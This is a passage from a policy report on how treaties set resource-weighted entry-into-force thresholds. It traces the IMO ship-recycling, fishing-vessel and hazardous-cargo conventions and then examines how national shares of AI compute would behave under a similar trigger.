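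Liberia supplied practically all of the 15.65 points of new tonnage, and Bangladesh added about 9.9 million GT of recycling volume. If only Liberia had joined, the treaty would have met the tonnage threshold but fallen 7.6 million GT short on recycling, a much larger gap than before. Bangladesh would easily have met the recycling condition without Liberia, but it would have brought the tonnage practically no closer to 40 per cent.

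Preparing Bangladesh to ratify took years. Since 2015, Norway had paid about $4 million for an IMO project that helped the country write a ratification plan and trained 900 shipyard workers and other specialists. Only five countries had yards large enough to make much difference to the treaty's entry into force, so getting one of them ready helped more than adding another dozen small flag states.

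The surplus was small compared with the fleets still outside the convention. A recycling volume of 23.85 million GT is 3 per cent of a fleet of 795 million, so if states without yards had added another 74 million or so, the recycling volume would have fallen below the threshold. The Marshall Islands, the third-largest register in the world, had 186.9 million GT, two and a half times that. Singapore and the Bahamas, also among the ten largest registers, were outside too. IMO's *Condition for Entry into Force of the Hong Kong Convention*, which lists recycling by country for 2006 to 2015, has no entry for any of the three. Hong Kong, the fourth-largest register, had roughly 130 million GT, judging by what it added to the ballast water total in 2020, but it could have joined only with China, which has large yards.

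If the Marshall Islands had joined a day before Bangladesh and Liberia, the three accessions would have raised the ratifying states' share of world tonnage to 58 per cent without bringing the convention into force. The Marshall Islands deposited its instrument on 18 January 2024, after the conditions had been met, so its fleet could no longer delay entry into force.

Whether a condition stays met therefore matters more in practice here than in the ballast water treaty. The first condition was met in 2019, the third in 2021 at the latest, and the second in June 2023. If each condition had been final once met, Liberia's joining would have brought the convention into force without Bangladesh. The text suggests instead that all three must hold at the same time for the same states, because the second and third conditions both refer to the fleets of the states counted under the first. The question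 did not have to be settled, because Liberia and Bangladesh deposited their instruments on the same day and all three conditions then held at once.

IMO had the tonnage total ready quickly this time. The depositary's notice, copied in Maritime Cook Islands' *Entry into force of the Hong Kong Convention 2009*, uses world fleet figures from the data company S&P Global that were six days old. IMO's question-and-answer page gives 45.91 per cent instead of 45.81, probably by mistake. The difference didn't matter because the total was almost six points above the threshold, but a tenth of a point was most of Finland's margin in 2016.

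### What the ten-year maximum does

Shipowners scrap ships when freight rates are low and keep them sailing when rates are high, so recycling volumes vary far more than fleet size. The table compares the world's recycling volume in selected years with the minimum that ratifying states would have needed if they held 40 per cent of that year's fleet. The last row combines IMO's fleet data with the recycling total in The Business Standard's *Bangladesh's share in ship recycling further increases* (2020).

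| Year | World fleet, million GT | Minimum recycling volume | Recycled worldwide that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 775 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 2008 | 831 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 2012 | 1,081 | 13.0 | 36.8 |
| 2015 | 1,212 | 14.5 | 21.8 |
| 2019 | 1,390 | 16.7 | 12.2 |

If the drafters had used only the latest year's recycling volume, no group of states could have met both the tonnage and the recycling conditions in 2007, 2008 or 2019, even if every recycling country in the world had joined. They met in May 2009, when 2008 was the latest full year, so they would have adopted a condition that was impossible to meet on the newest data. In 2012, by contrast, India alone recycled almost enough to meet the recycling condition.

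Taking each state's best year in ten removes this problem. A bad year has no effect on the count, and a good one raises it at once and keeps it up for a decade. IMO's secretariat treats the result as a measure of each state's present capacity. That is reasonable up to a point, since a yard that is short of ships can still scrap them when they come, but a yard can also close. India counted for 12.2 million GT in 2023 because of what it had scrapped in 2012. It recycled 1.86 million GT in 2024 and 2.99 million GT in 2025, according to The Week's *5 policy moves that crowned India the world's top ship recycling nation* (2026), and the 2025 figure made it the world's largest recycler.

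Adding up each state's own best year also gives a higher total than the best joint year whenever the peaks fall at different times. For 2006 to 2015 the choice made little difference, since all five big recyclers peaked in 2012. Bangladesh has since had a better year. If the best joint year is used instead, the highest total for the 22 states among the years with figures in IMO's table is about 22.7 million GT, in 2012. That is 3.15 per cent, which still meets the requirement.

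The weakness of a ten-year maximum is that it falls suddenly when an old peak drops out of the window. The depositary's notice in June 2023 used volumes for 2012 to 2021, so India's record year, 2012, was the oldest one that counted. Earlier IMO notes did not all end the window at the same point. The windows in the 2014 and 2021 notes ran up to the previous calendar year, and according to the 2014 note, the statistics usually come out in April or May. The note with volumes for 2006 to 2015 used a window that ended a year earlier than that, as the 2023 count did, although it already gave the world fleet for 2016. If IMO had followed the 2014 and 2021 notes, the window in June 2023 would have been 2013 to 2022, which would have excluded India's record year.

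India's highest volume between 2013 and 2015 was 8.1 million GT. With that figure instead of 12.2 million, and a lower one for Turkey, the 22 states would have had about 19.6 million GT, or 2.7 per cent of their fleet. They would not have met the condition unless India had scrapped about 10 million GT in some year after 2015. The choice between two windows one year apart may therefore have decided whether the treaty could enter into force. The 2022 data may not have been available by 26 June, and the words "preceding 10 years" do not specify calendar years or a cut-off.

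The convention would probably have entered into force only five months later than it did, because Pakistan joined on 30 November 2023 and its 5.4 million GT from 2013 would have raised the total to about 3.5 per cent.

### Entry into force

Pakistan and the Marshall Islands were the last to join during the 24-month wait, according to the deposit dates in the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Hong Kong International Convention for the safe and environmentally sound recycling*). Under Article 17, both became bound on the same day as the earlier members. Including them, IMO (2025) counted 24 parties with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage.

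The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025 without a new recycling calculation, because the date had been settled two years earlier. The parties might well have failed a new calculation. A fleet of that size needs a recycling volume of at least 27 million GT. Bangladesh had about 9.9 million, so India, Pakistan and Turkey would have had to supply about 17 million from their best years since 2015. Those three countries together recycled 9.9 million in 2015.

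## The Cape Town Agreement and the HNS Convention: fixed quantities and yearly reports

The Hong Kong Convention's recycling requirement grows when states with large fleets join. Two other IMO treaties use fixed amounts. The Cape Town Agreement, on the safety of fishing vessels, needed states with 3,600 vessels between them. The HNS Convention, on compensation for accidents at sea involving hazardous and noxious substances, needed states that had received 40 million tonnes of certain cargoes in a year. Governments met both conditions in the first half of 2026, and both treaties will enter into force in 2027.

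A threshold set as a fixed amount does not depend on a world total, so growth outside the treaty cannot push the ratifying states back below it. The depositary also needs no figures from states that have stayed out. The lawyers drafting the Montreal Protocol doubted they could get those figures.

The drawback of a fixed amount is that the total resource can grow or shrink. In the earlier example of states A, B and C, a threshold of 60 million H100-equivalents is 60 per cent of the world total in year 1, and A has a veto because B and C together hold only 50 million. By year 3 the total has doubled, so the same threshold is only 30 per cent, and either A, with 70 million, or C, with 100 million, could meet it alone. A treaty whose negotiators wanted it to cover most of the world's compute could then enter into force with about a third. If the resource shrinks instead, a threshold that states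 could once have met can become unreachable.

### Fishing vessels: half the world fleet, then 14,000, then 3,600

Governments adopted the first international convention on the safety of fishing vessels at Torremolinos, Spain, on 2 April 1977. It set construction and equipment standards for new vessels at least 24 metres long. According to the text in i-law's *Torremolinos International Convention for the Safety of Fishing Vessels, 1977*, the convention would enter into force a year after it had been joined by fifteen states whose fleets together made up at least 50 per cent, by number, of the world's fishing vessels of that length. The entry-into-force article did not specify a date or source for the world count.

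Enough states joined the convention, but it still did not enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Torremolinos International Convention for the safety of fishing vessels, 1977* shows that at least fifteen had joined by January 1990, including Norway, Spain, Peru and Chile. Japan, China and South Korea are not on the list.

Governments tried again with a protocol in 1993. The preamble to the Centre for International Law's text of the *1993 Torremolinos Protocol Relating to the 1977 Torremolinos International Convention* (1993) attributes the convention's failure to certain provisions that had caused difficulties for states "with substantial fishing fleets under their flags". A trigger weighted by fleet size cannot be met without some of those states, so their objections to the technical rules were enough to keep the convention from entering into force.

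The protocol replaced the share with a number, requiring at least fifteen states with a combined 14,000 vessels of 24 metres or more to join. The depositary no longer had to count the world fleet, but if only fifteen states joined, they would need an average of more than 900 vessels each. IMO now puts the world's fishing vessels of that length at more than 45,000, using data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which makes 14,000 a little under a third.

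Again enough states joined, but their combined fleets fell short of the required 14,000 vessels. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Torremolinos Protocol of 1993 Relating to the Torremolinos International Convention* lists fifteen states by February 2009, including Norway, France, Germany and Italy, but also Kiribati and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The preamble to the next treaty, in the copy published by the University of Oregon, again attributes the failure to the difficulties of states with substantial fleets.

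That treaty was the Cape Town Agreement of 2012. Delegates from 57 IMO members negotiated it, and the criteria for entry into force were one of the hardest points. SAnews' *Praise for SA in helping secure fishing agreement* (2012) reports that Asian and European countries reached an impasse over them, which a South African team helped to resolve. The compromise required 22 states with 3,600 vessels of 24 metres or more "operating on the high seas".

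This lowered the vessel threshold by about three quarters, but the real cut was smaller because the 1993 number included vessels that fish only in their own country's waters and the new one does not. The narrower count fits the agreement, which lets a government exempt vessels that work only in its own exclusive economic zone (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast) if it considers their safety rules adequate.

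The negotiators also eased the obligations. According to IMO's *The Torremolinos International Convention for the Safety of Fishing Vessels*, governments can phase in the radio rules over ten years and the rules on life-saving and navigation equipment over five. This makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement's success came from the lower number. States with large fleets had objected to the rules, and a lower number alone would have brought the treaty into force without those states.

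### Who counts the vessels, and when

The agreement left open how the depositary should count fishing vessels, so the conference asked IMO's Maritime Safety Committee to settle this by the start of 2014. The committee did so in June 2013 with the *Procedure for calculating the number of fishing vessels of each Contracting State* (2013). IMO first asks each state for its number when it joins. If the state gives none, IMO asks the FAO for the number the state has reported under a separate fisheries agreement. If that is missing too, IMO searches the databases of regional fisheries bodies or other maritime databases. The state then has 60 days to confirm the figure or supply a better one. If it does not reply, IMO uses the figure it found.

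A state that stays silent therefore cannot delay the count. The procedure also counts vessels "authorized to operate" on the high seas, whereas the agreement counts vessels "operating" there. This makes the test easier to apply, because a government can check its fishing licences more easily than it can establish where each vessel went, but an authorised vessel may spend the year in coastal waters.

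Under the Cape Town procedure, a state has to submit a figure only once, and that figure stays in the total unless the state or IMO revises it. The final count can therefore combine figures from 2013, when Iceland and Norway joined, with Argentina's from 2026. The Paris Agreement's table also mixed years. The 1993 protocol had required a new figure by the end of each year, though its text provided no penalty for a state that sent nothing.

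The table shows the total at several dates. The first row comes from IMO's *Accession by Germany and ratification by South Africa* (2016), and the second from Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Cape Town Agreement Can Improve Commercial Fishing Safety* (2022, updated 2023). The later rows come from IMO, except for the October 2025 total, which comes from Maritime Review's *Getting on board the Cape Town Agreement*.

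| Date | States | Vessels | Joined since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 7 | 884 | |
| September 2023 | 21 | 2,603 | 14 states |
| Mid-2024 | 22 | 2,636 | Nicaragua |
| December 2024 | 23 | 2,935 | Namibia |
| October 2025 | 25 | 3,016 | Ghana, Vanuatu |
| 24 February 2026 | 28 | 3,754 | Solomon Islands, South Korea, Argentina |

Nicaragua became the twenty-second state in October 2023, which left only the vessel requirement unmet. Meeting it took another 28 months. Before Argentina joined, the total was 3,287 vessels, 313 short of the required 3,600. Argentina declared 467, which put the total 154 over the threshold. Namibia had contributed about 300, so the agreement would also have stayed out of force without Namibia.

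Ghana had joined in October 2025, but according to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for entry into force* (2026), it declared its 79 vessels only on 4 February 2026. The delay made no difference, because Argentina's vessels would have been enough without them. If Ghana's 79 had completed the total, the entry-into-force date would have been open to argument. The agreement counts twelve months from the day on which states with 3,600 vessels "have expressed their consent", and Ghana had done that in October, so the twelve months could have started almost four months before anyone knew the total had been reached.

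The Cape Town Agreement will enter into force on 24 February 2027, almost fifty years after the Torremolinos conference. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Cape Town Agreement of 2012* shows that the United Kingdom became the twenty-ninth state to join, a month after Argentina. The required 3,600 vessels are about 8 per cent of the world fleet, which IMO (2026) puts at 45,000, whereas negotiators in 1977 wanted half. Vessels that never leave coastal waters account for much of the gap, but some states, including China, have not joined.

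### Why the HNS Convention counts cargo

The HNS Convention of 1996 covers damage from cargoes such as chemicals and liquefied gas. Shipowners must carry insurance, and a fund financed by the companies that receive these cargoes provides further compensation. The fund has a general account and separate accounts for oil, liquefied natural gas (LNG) and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG).

Under the 2010 protocol, which replaced the original terms, the HNS Convention enters into force eighteen months after two conditions are met. Twelve states must join, four of them with at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each. Companies in those twelve states must also have received a total of at least 40 million tonnes of cargo contributing to the general account during the preceding calendar year. Oil does not count towards that total.

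An absolute amount makes sense here. The companies in the first states to join must share the cost of any accident, and the more cargo they receive, the less each pays per tonne. Cargo received in countries outside the fund does not affect what they pay. The amount has not changed since 1996, although bulk shipments of chemicals are increasing, so it probably represents a smaller share of world trade than it did then. That would be a serious fault in a treaty meant to cover most of a resource, but a fund needs only enough contributors to share the cost.

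### When the report is part of ratification

The original convention also required 40 million tonnes of cargo and counted only what the states concerned had reported to the Secretary-General (Algazzar, 2021). No one else kept a register of who received which chemicals. Most of the states that ratified never sent the figures, so their cargo could not count, and the condition could have stayed legally unmet even if the ratifying states had together received 40 million tonnes.

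The *2010 HNS Protocol* (2010), which governments adopted by consensus on 30 April of that year, made the report a condition of joining. Under Article 20, a state must send its cargo data for the preceding calendar year with its instrument, and the Secretary-General must refuse an instrument that arrives without them. The state must then report again by 31 May every year until the protocol enters into force for it. A state that misses a year stops being a contracting state until it sends the missing data.

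A state that stops reporting therefore no longer counts toward the required twelve, its cargo tonnes are left out of the total, and its ships no longer count toward the gross tonnage condition. It does not have to join again, because the suspension ends once it submits the data.

The yearly reports update only the numerator, the ratifying states' total. If a state's imports fall, its weight falls, so the total can shrink even if no state withdraws. According to Maritime Professional's *Hazardous Cargo Compensation Regime Close to Entry into Force* (2026), the first eight states received more than 22 million tonnes in 2024 but 21.6 million in 2025.

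### The count of April and May 2026

Ratifications came slowly. IMO's *2020 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2022) lists six contracting states in May 2022, and two more had joined by early 2026. On 14 April 2026, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their instruments together, bringing the number of contracting states to twelve. IMO's *Ratification by Germany, acceptance by the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026) puts their combined cargo for 2025 at 27.8 million tonnes.

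This and the 22 million that the other eight had reported for 2024 came to about 50 million, well past the threshold. IMO did not add the two figures together, because the protocol requires every state's figure to cover the preceding calendar year and the eight had until 31 May to report on 2025. In effect, the total restarts from zero each January and grows as reports come in. If the four had joined in December 2025 with similar figures for 2024, IMO could have counted them at once, and the protocol would have entered into force in June 2027.

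The reports instead arrived over the following weeks, and IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) gives 29 May as the date states met the conditions. The protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027.

| State | Cargo for the general account in 2025, million tonnes | Joined in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 11.47 | yes |
| Belgium | 9.70 | yes |
| Turkey | 7.63 | |
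| South Africa | 4.74 | |
| France | 3.83 | |
| Sweden | 3.65 | yes |
| Germany | 3.02 | yes |
| Canada | 2.20 | |
| Norway | 1.90 | |
| Denmark | 0.95 | |
| Estonia | 0.39 | |
| Slovakia | 0 | |
| Total | 49.48 | |

Reported cargo exceeded the required 40 million tonnes by 9.48 million. Only the Netherlands and Belgium each received more than that surplus, Belgium narrowly, so no other single state's absence could have kept the cargo condition from being met. The condition on the number of states was met with exactly the twelve required, which made landlocked Slovakia, which reported zero for every account, as necessary as the Netherlands. If Slovakia had missed the deadline while the tonnage was still unconfirmed, its suspension would have left eleven states and delayed the convention's entry into force until it reported.

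By the end of June a thirteenth state had joined, according to the HNS Convention's website (2026). The contracting states must still submit reports for 2026 by 31 May 2027, six months before entry into force. The protocol has no rule on whether a suspension during the eighteen months could undo a condition already met. As with the ballast water treaty, the natural reading is that the date does not change and the suspended state is not bound until it reports.

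The HNS clause also avoids the doubt that Ghana's late declaration could have caused under the Cape Town Agreement. Its second condition is met when the Secretary-General "has received information", not when the cargo arrived or the state joined. A late report therefore delays the start of the period before entry into force, but the start date is still clear.

### What a report can and cannot settle

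Compulsory reports can still be wrong. In April, Belgium reported that it had received no LPG in 2025. Seven weeks later its figure was 2.66 million tonnes, the third highest of the twelve. The change did not affect entry into force because LPG has its own account, but an error of that size in the general account would have cut the surplus by more than a quarter.

Outsiders would have trouble finding such errors. Under the guidelines that the HNS Convention (2014) published for governments, states have to report only their totals before entry into force, without naming the companies or the quantities each received, though they need that information to work out the totals. The main check is financial, as with IMO's membership dues. Once the fund is running, companies pay according to the cargo they receive, so a government that inflated its figures could expect questions from its own importers.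 A government that wanted to delay the convention would have reason to understate its figures, though it could more easily cause delay by not ratifying.

If a state does not report its fishing vessels under the Cape Town Agreement, IMO can fill the gap from lists kept by other bodies, so there is no reason to reject the state's ratification. No outside list of chemical cargo is good enough to use, so the HNS protocol requires states to report the figures themselves. When a state's weight depends on its own report, the report has to be part of ratification. Otherwise, a treaty can collect signatures for years without the numbers that would bring it into force. If a treaty on compute had this requirement, a government that withheld its data would not count as having ratified.

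Refusing instruments that lack the required figures can secure data only from states that want to join. A rule based on shares would also need figures from the other states to calculate a world total. The HNS protocol does not need a world total, so it avoids this problem.

### A lower threshold for staying in force

Under most treaties with a resource-weighted trigger, measurement stops once the treaty is in force. Under the HNS protocol it continues, because a fund that loses its contributors cannot pay. Article 26 ends the protocol if fewer than six states remain. It also ends the protocol if the cargo received in a calendar year falls below 30 million tonnes, effective twelve months after the data for that year were due. If the total is between 25 and 30 million tonnes, the fund's assembly may keep the protocol in force if it considers the drop exceptional and unlikely to recur, but it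 may not do so in more than two subsequent years.

The ten-million-tonne gap between the two thresholds keeps an ordinary bad year from ending a treaty that has only just started. On the 2025 figures, the total would have to fall by almost two fifths to reach the lower threshold. The cargo received by the Netherlands and Belgium would matter as much after entry into force as before. If both states left, the total would fall below the lower threshold, since the other ten received 28.3 million tonnes, and the assembly could hardly call that drop unlikely to recur.

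## AI compute: how quickly national shares change

The world's merchant fleet, the denominator in IMO's tonnage thresholds, grew by about 5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI compute is growing by about 150 per cent a year. At that rate, the world total would more than double in the eleven months that the Paris Agreement took to enter into force. As the example of states A, B and C showed, national shares change only if some countries grow faster than others. This is hard to establish because estimates of national shares depend on the method and companies often use chips located in another country.

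### The growth of the total

According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

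Chip makers rarely publish sales by model, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from the companies' reported revenue.

The 2.5-fold rate is the growth in companies' quarterly additions, whereas a trigger would be based on the whole stock. If additions grow at a steady rate for a few years, the stock grows at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in capacity over one recent year at 2.6-fold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 included the surge of 2023.

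The world's stock of AI compute was probably around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This is a rough inference from two Epoch AI estimates, which imply that China had about 2 million, or about a tenth of the total.

If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold each year, the compute counted in a snapshot would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. Ships stay in service for decades, so a table of national fleets goes out of date much more slowly.

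### Why estimates of national shares differ

Epoch AI counts AI compute by where the chips are located, which gives the United States 72 per cent and China about 10 per cent. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where the chips went next, and Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes itself. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on these estimates, the United States received 78 per cent of the compute delivered in the first half of 2026. The same report gives China about 18 per cent of chips by number.

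An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, covers large clusters of AI chips and gives the United States about three quarters of total performance and China 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same figures. Counting buildings gives a very different result. The Asset cites a figure from the insurer Allianz Trade that puts 45 per cent of the world's data centres in the United States, but this counts a small server hall the same as a gigawatt campus.

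| Measure | United States, % | China, % |
|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72 | about 10 |
| Compute delivered in the first half of 2026, by location | 78 | |
| AI chips, by number | | about 18 |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75 | 15 |
| Data centres of all kinds, by number | 45 | |

The cluster count includes only the clusters that researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information. If the count misses Chinese clusters, China's true share in May 2025 was above 15 per cent, and the gap to the customs figure is wider. The difference in dates probably explains part of the gap, since the United States has taken most of the compute delivered since May 2025.

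Counting by owner changes the shares again. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Those five alone nearly match the American share by location, so with other American owners included, the American share by ownership is almost certainly higher. American companies often build data centres abroad, so a compute treaty would need a rule on which state those chips count for, just as ships count for the state where they are registered.

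The company that owns AI chips and the company that uses them can be different. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to their owners.

National shares also depend on the unit used to measure compute. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export controls, and it counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents because that unit measures peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has more and faster memory than an H100, and memory often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Epoch AI now publishes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. China's weight would probably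 be larger if compute were measured this way.

Even a precise reference date leaves some doubt about which chips count. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, but the chip may start work weeks or months later. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock rises by a quarter in three months. The same delay in every country would not change shares, but a country where new data centres wait longer for electricity would have more of its chips in storage.

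### Only unequal growth changes shares

Let s_i(0) be country i's share today and g_i the factor by which its compute multiplies each year. After t years, its share is

s_i(t) = s_i(0) g_i^t ÷ Σ_j s_j(0) g_j^t

where the sum runs over all countries. This extends the earlier formula for ratifiers and outsiders to any number of countries. If every country has the same g, then g^t cancels out and no share moves.

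Suppose that American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Chinese compute 3-fold and everyone else's 3.5-fold, starting from Epoch AI's shares by location.

| Share of world compute, % | Yearly growth | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5-fold | 72 | 65.9 | 59.2 | 51.9 |
| China | 3-fold | 10 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| All others | 3.5-fold | 18 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
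| United States and China | | 82 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| World total (now = 1) | | 1 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 21.7 |

After three years the United States would have almost 16 times as much compute as now, but its share would have fallen by 20 percentage points. Under a 75 per cent threshold, the United States and China could bring a treaty into force on their own now or a year from now, but after two years they would need at least one other country. If every country's compute grew at the same rate, the two would hold 82 per cent throughout. The American share moves by six points in the first year here, as much as it moved in the Kyoto table between the 1990 and 2002 figures.

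Much smaller differences in growth also change national shares. If compute grew 2.75-fold a year in the rest of the world and 2.5-fold in the United States, the American share would fall by two percentage points in a year. Two points is a small error in an estimate of national compute, but it is fourteen times the margin by which the ballast water treaty passed its threshold.

The growth rates in the table are invented, and the latest data suggest the opposite trend. If the stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the United States keeps receiving 78 per cent of new deliveries, its share of the stock will rise from 72 per cent to about 76 per cent after one year and 77 per cent after two. It would then level off near 78 per cent, because a country's share of a fast-growing stock soon approaches its share of new deliveries.

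### A snapshot from 2019

In 2019, drafters who wanted to weight states by computing power would probably have used TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The June 2019 list had 219 machines in China, 116 in the United States, 29 in Japan, 19 in France and 14 in Germany. Weighting by number of machines would have given China 43.8 per cent, the United States 23.2 per cent, and Japan, France and Germany 12.4 per cent between them, more than half the American share. Weighting by speed would have given the United States about 38 per cent and China about 30 per cent.

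By May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares in Epoch AI's cluster count. Part of the reason is that the machines differ. TOP500 ranks computers on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while AI chips do large amounts of low-precision arithmetic. Ownership also shifted from governments and universities to companies, and the companies that spent most were American. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 to 80 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

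A table based on the number of machines in 2019 would therefore have given the veto to the wrong country. With a 60 per cent threshold, China could have blocked a treaty by itself, whereas on today's shares of compute the United States could do so and China could not.

Later snapshots would also have gone out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 270,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2022, and more than twice that in the first quarter of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, over seven times Nvidia's sales for 2022.

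Any snapshot would also give most states no weight. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres with the compute for advanced AI. The other 160 or so members of the United Nations could count towards a required number of ratifications, as developing countries did under Kyoto, but not towards a required share of compute.

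### Planned campuses and the power to run them

Most countries other than the United States and China have so little compute that one large campus could multiply their share. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster list included plans for such campuses. Epoch AI estimated most of their capacities from announced power and calls the figures very rough.

| Planned campus | Country | Power, gigawatts | Capacity, million H100-equivalents | Planned for |
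|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, phase 2 | United Arab Emirates | 5 | 20 | 2030 |
| DataVolt Neom, phase 2 | Saudi Arabia | 1.5 | 5.1 | 2031 |
| South-west Korea | South Korea | 3 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| Fluidstack | France | 1 | 1.3 | 2028 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | India | 1 | 1.1 | 2027 |
| Meta, Louisiana | United States | 2.3 | 5.1 | 2030 |
| Stargate Abilene, phase 3 | United States | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2027 |

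The campus in Abu Dhabi would have about as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Its share in 2030 would depend on how much everyone else builds. If the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the campus would have 1 per cent of it.

Growth at that rate would run into a shortage of electricity. At the Abu Dhabi ratio of 4 million units per gigawatt, 2 billion units would need almost 500 gigawatts. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on an International Energy Agency study of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and describes power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. Unless chips become far more efficient than Epoch AI's list assumed, the total will have to grow more slowly. A 5-gigawatt campus would then make up much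 more than 1 per cent of the total, and a tenth of it if the total were 50 gigawatts.

Grid limits affect shares only if they hold back some countries more than others. If American projects wait years for a grid connection while Gulf states build their own power stations on schedule, the American share will fall. But in April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the worldwide build-out of compute.

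### Export controls and Chinese production

Export controls have already changed shares within a few months. From late 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, two chips slowed down to comply with American rules. In the second quarter of 2023 they made up 19 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia sold, on Epoch AI's estimates. The United States extended its controls to both chips that October. In the first quarter of 2024 their replacement, the H20, made up less than 4 per cent. Huawei partly filled the gap that quarter, with chips equal in computing power to about 45,000 Nvidia H100s, against 21,000 for the H20.

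Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that nearly all AI chips now in data centres are American designs. American licensing decisions therefore limit how fast almost any other country can add AI compute, including countries that have nothing to do with China.

China's own output is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that Chinese capacity will grow about 40 per cent a year, from 1,037 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. At that rate, China's share would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent in three years if capacity in the rest of the world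 grew 2.5-fold a year, whereas the invented growth rates above would raise it to 12.5 per cent.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives a wider range. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies in four cases. In 2030, the United States would have three to five times as much if Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud providers, and five to 17 times as much if it enforces strict controls. The ratio within each range depends on how fast China expands chip production.

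If the two countries together kept 82 per cent of the world total, a ratio of three would give China 20.5 per cent and a ratio of 17 would give it 4.6 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, China would have a veto in the first case but fall far short of one in the second. The calculation is approximate because some of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries.

### Chips in one country, users in another

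A company can use a data centre from anywhere with a network connection. A World Bank report describes compute as "highly tradable across borders". Chinese companies have got around export controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to Rhodium Group, closes the loophole for Chinese AI developers that rent American compute overseas. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia, where there is a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. The department then added seven companies from the region to its list of restricted firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

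Because chips can be used remotely, national shares depend on whether compute is counted by location, owner or user. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could count for any of the three countries, and a badly worded treaty could count it twice. If a fifth of the compute outside the United States and China served Chinese companies, China's share would be 13.6 per cent by use, compared with 10 per cent by location, and the other countries' share would be 14.4 per cent instead of 18. If the new rule cut off that access completely, China's share by use would fall back to 10 per cent even though no chip had moved.

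Use is also hard to define. Bresnick describes American data centres that rent capacity to companies offering Chinese models to customers around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Counting the chips in such data centres towards China's share because they run Chinese models would make little sense in a treaty on data centres, but it might make sense in one on who profits from AI.

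Location is probably the most workable basis for assigning compute to countries. A government can license and inspect the data centres on its own territory, and others can check its figures against customs records. The drawback is that a country with many rented-out data centres would have a large weight without deciding how the chips are used. Its ratification would still matter, since it could enforce the treaty's limits at those data centres.

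### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI drew on indictments and press reports about diverted chips and left out compute that Chinese customers rent abroad.

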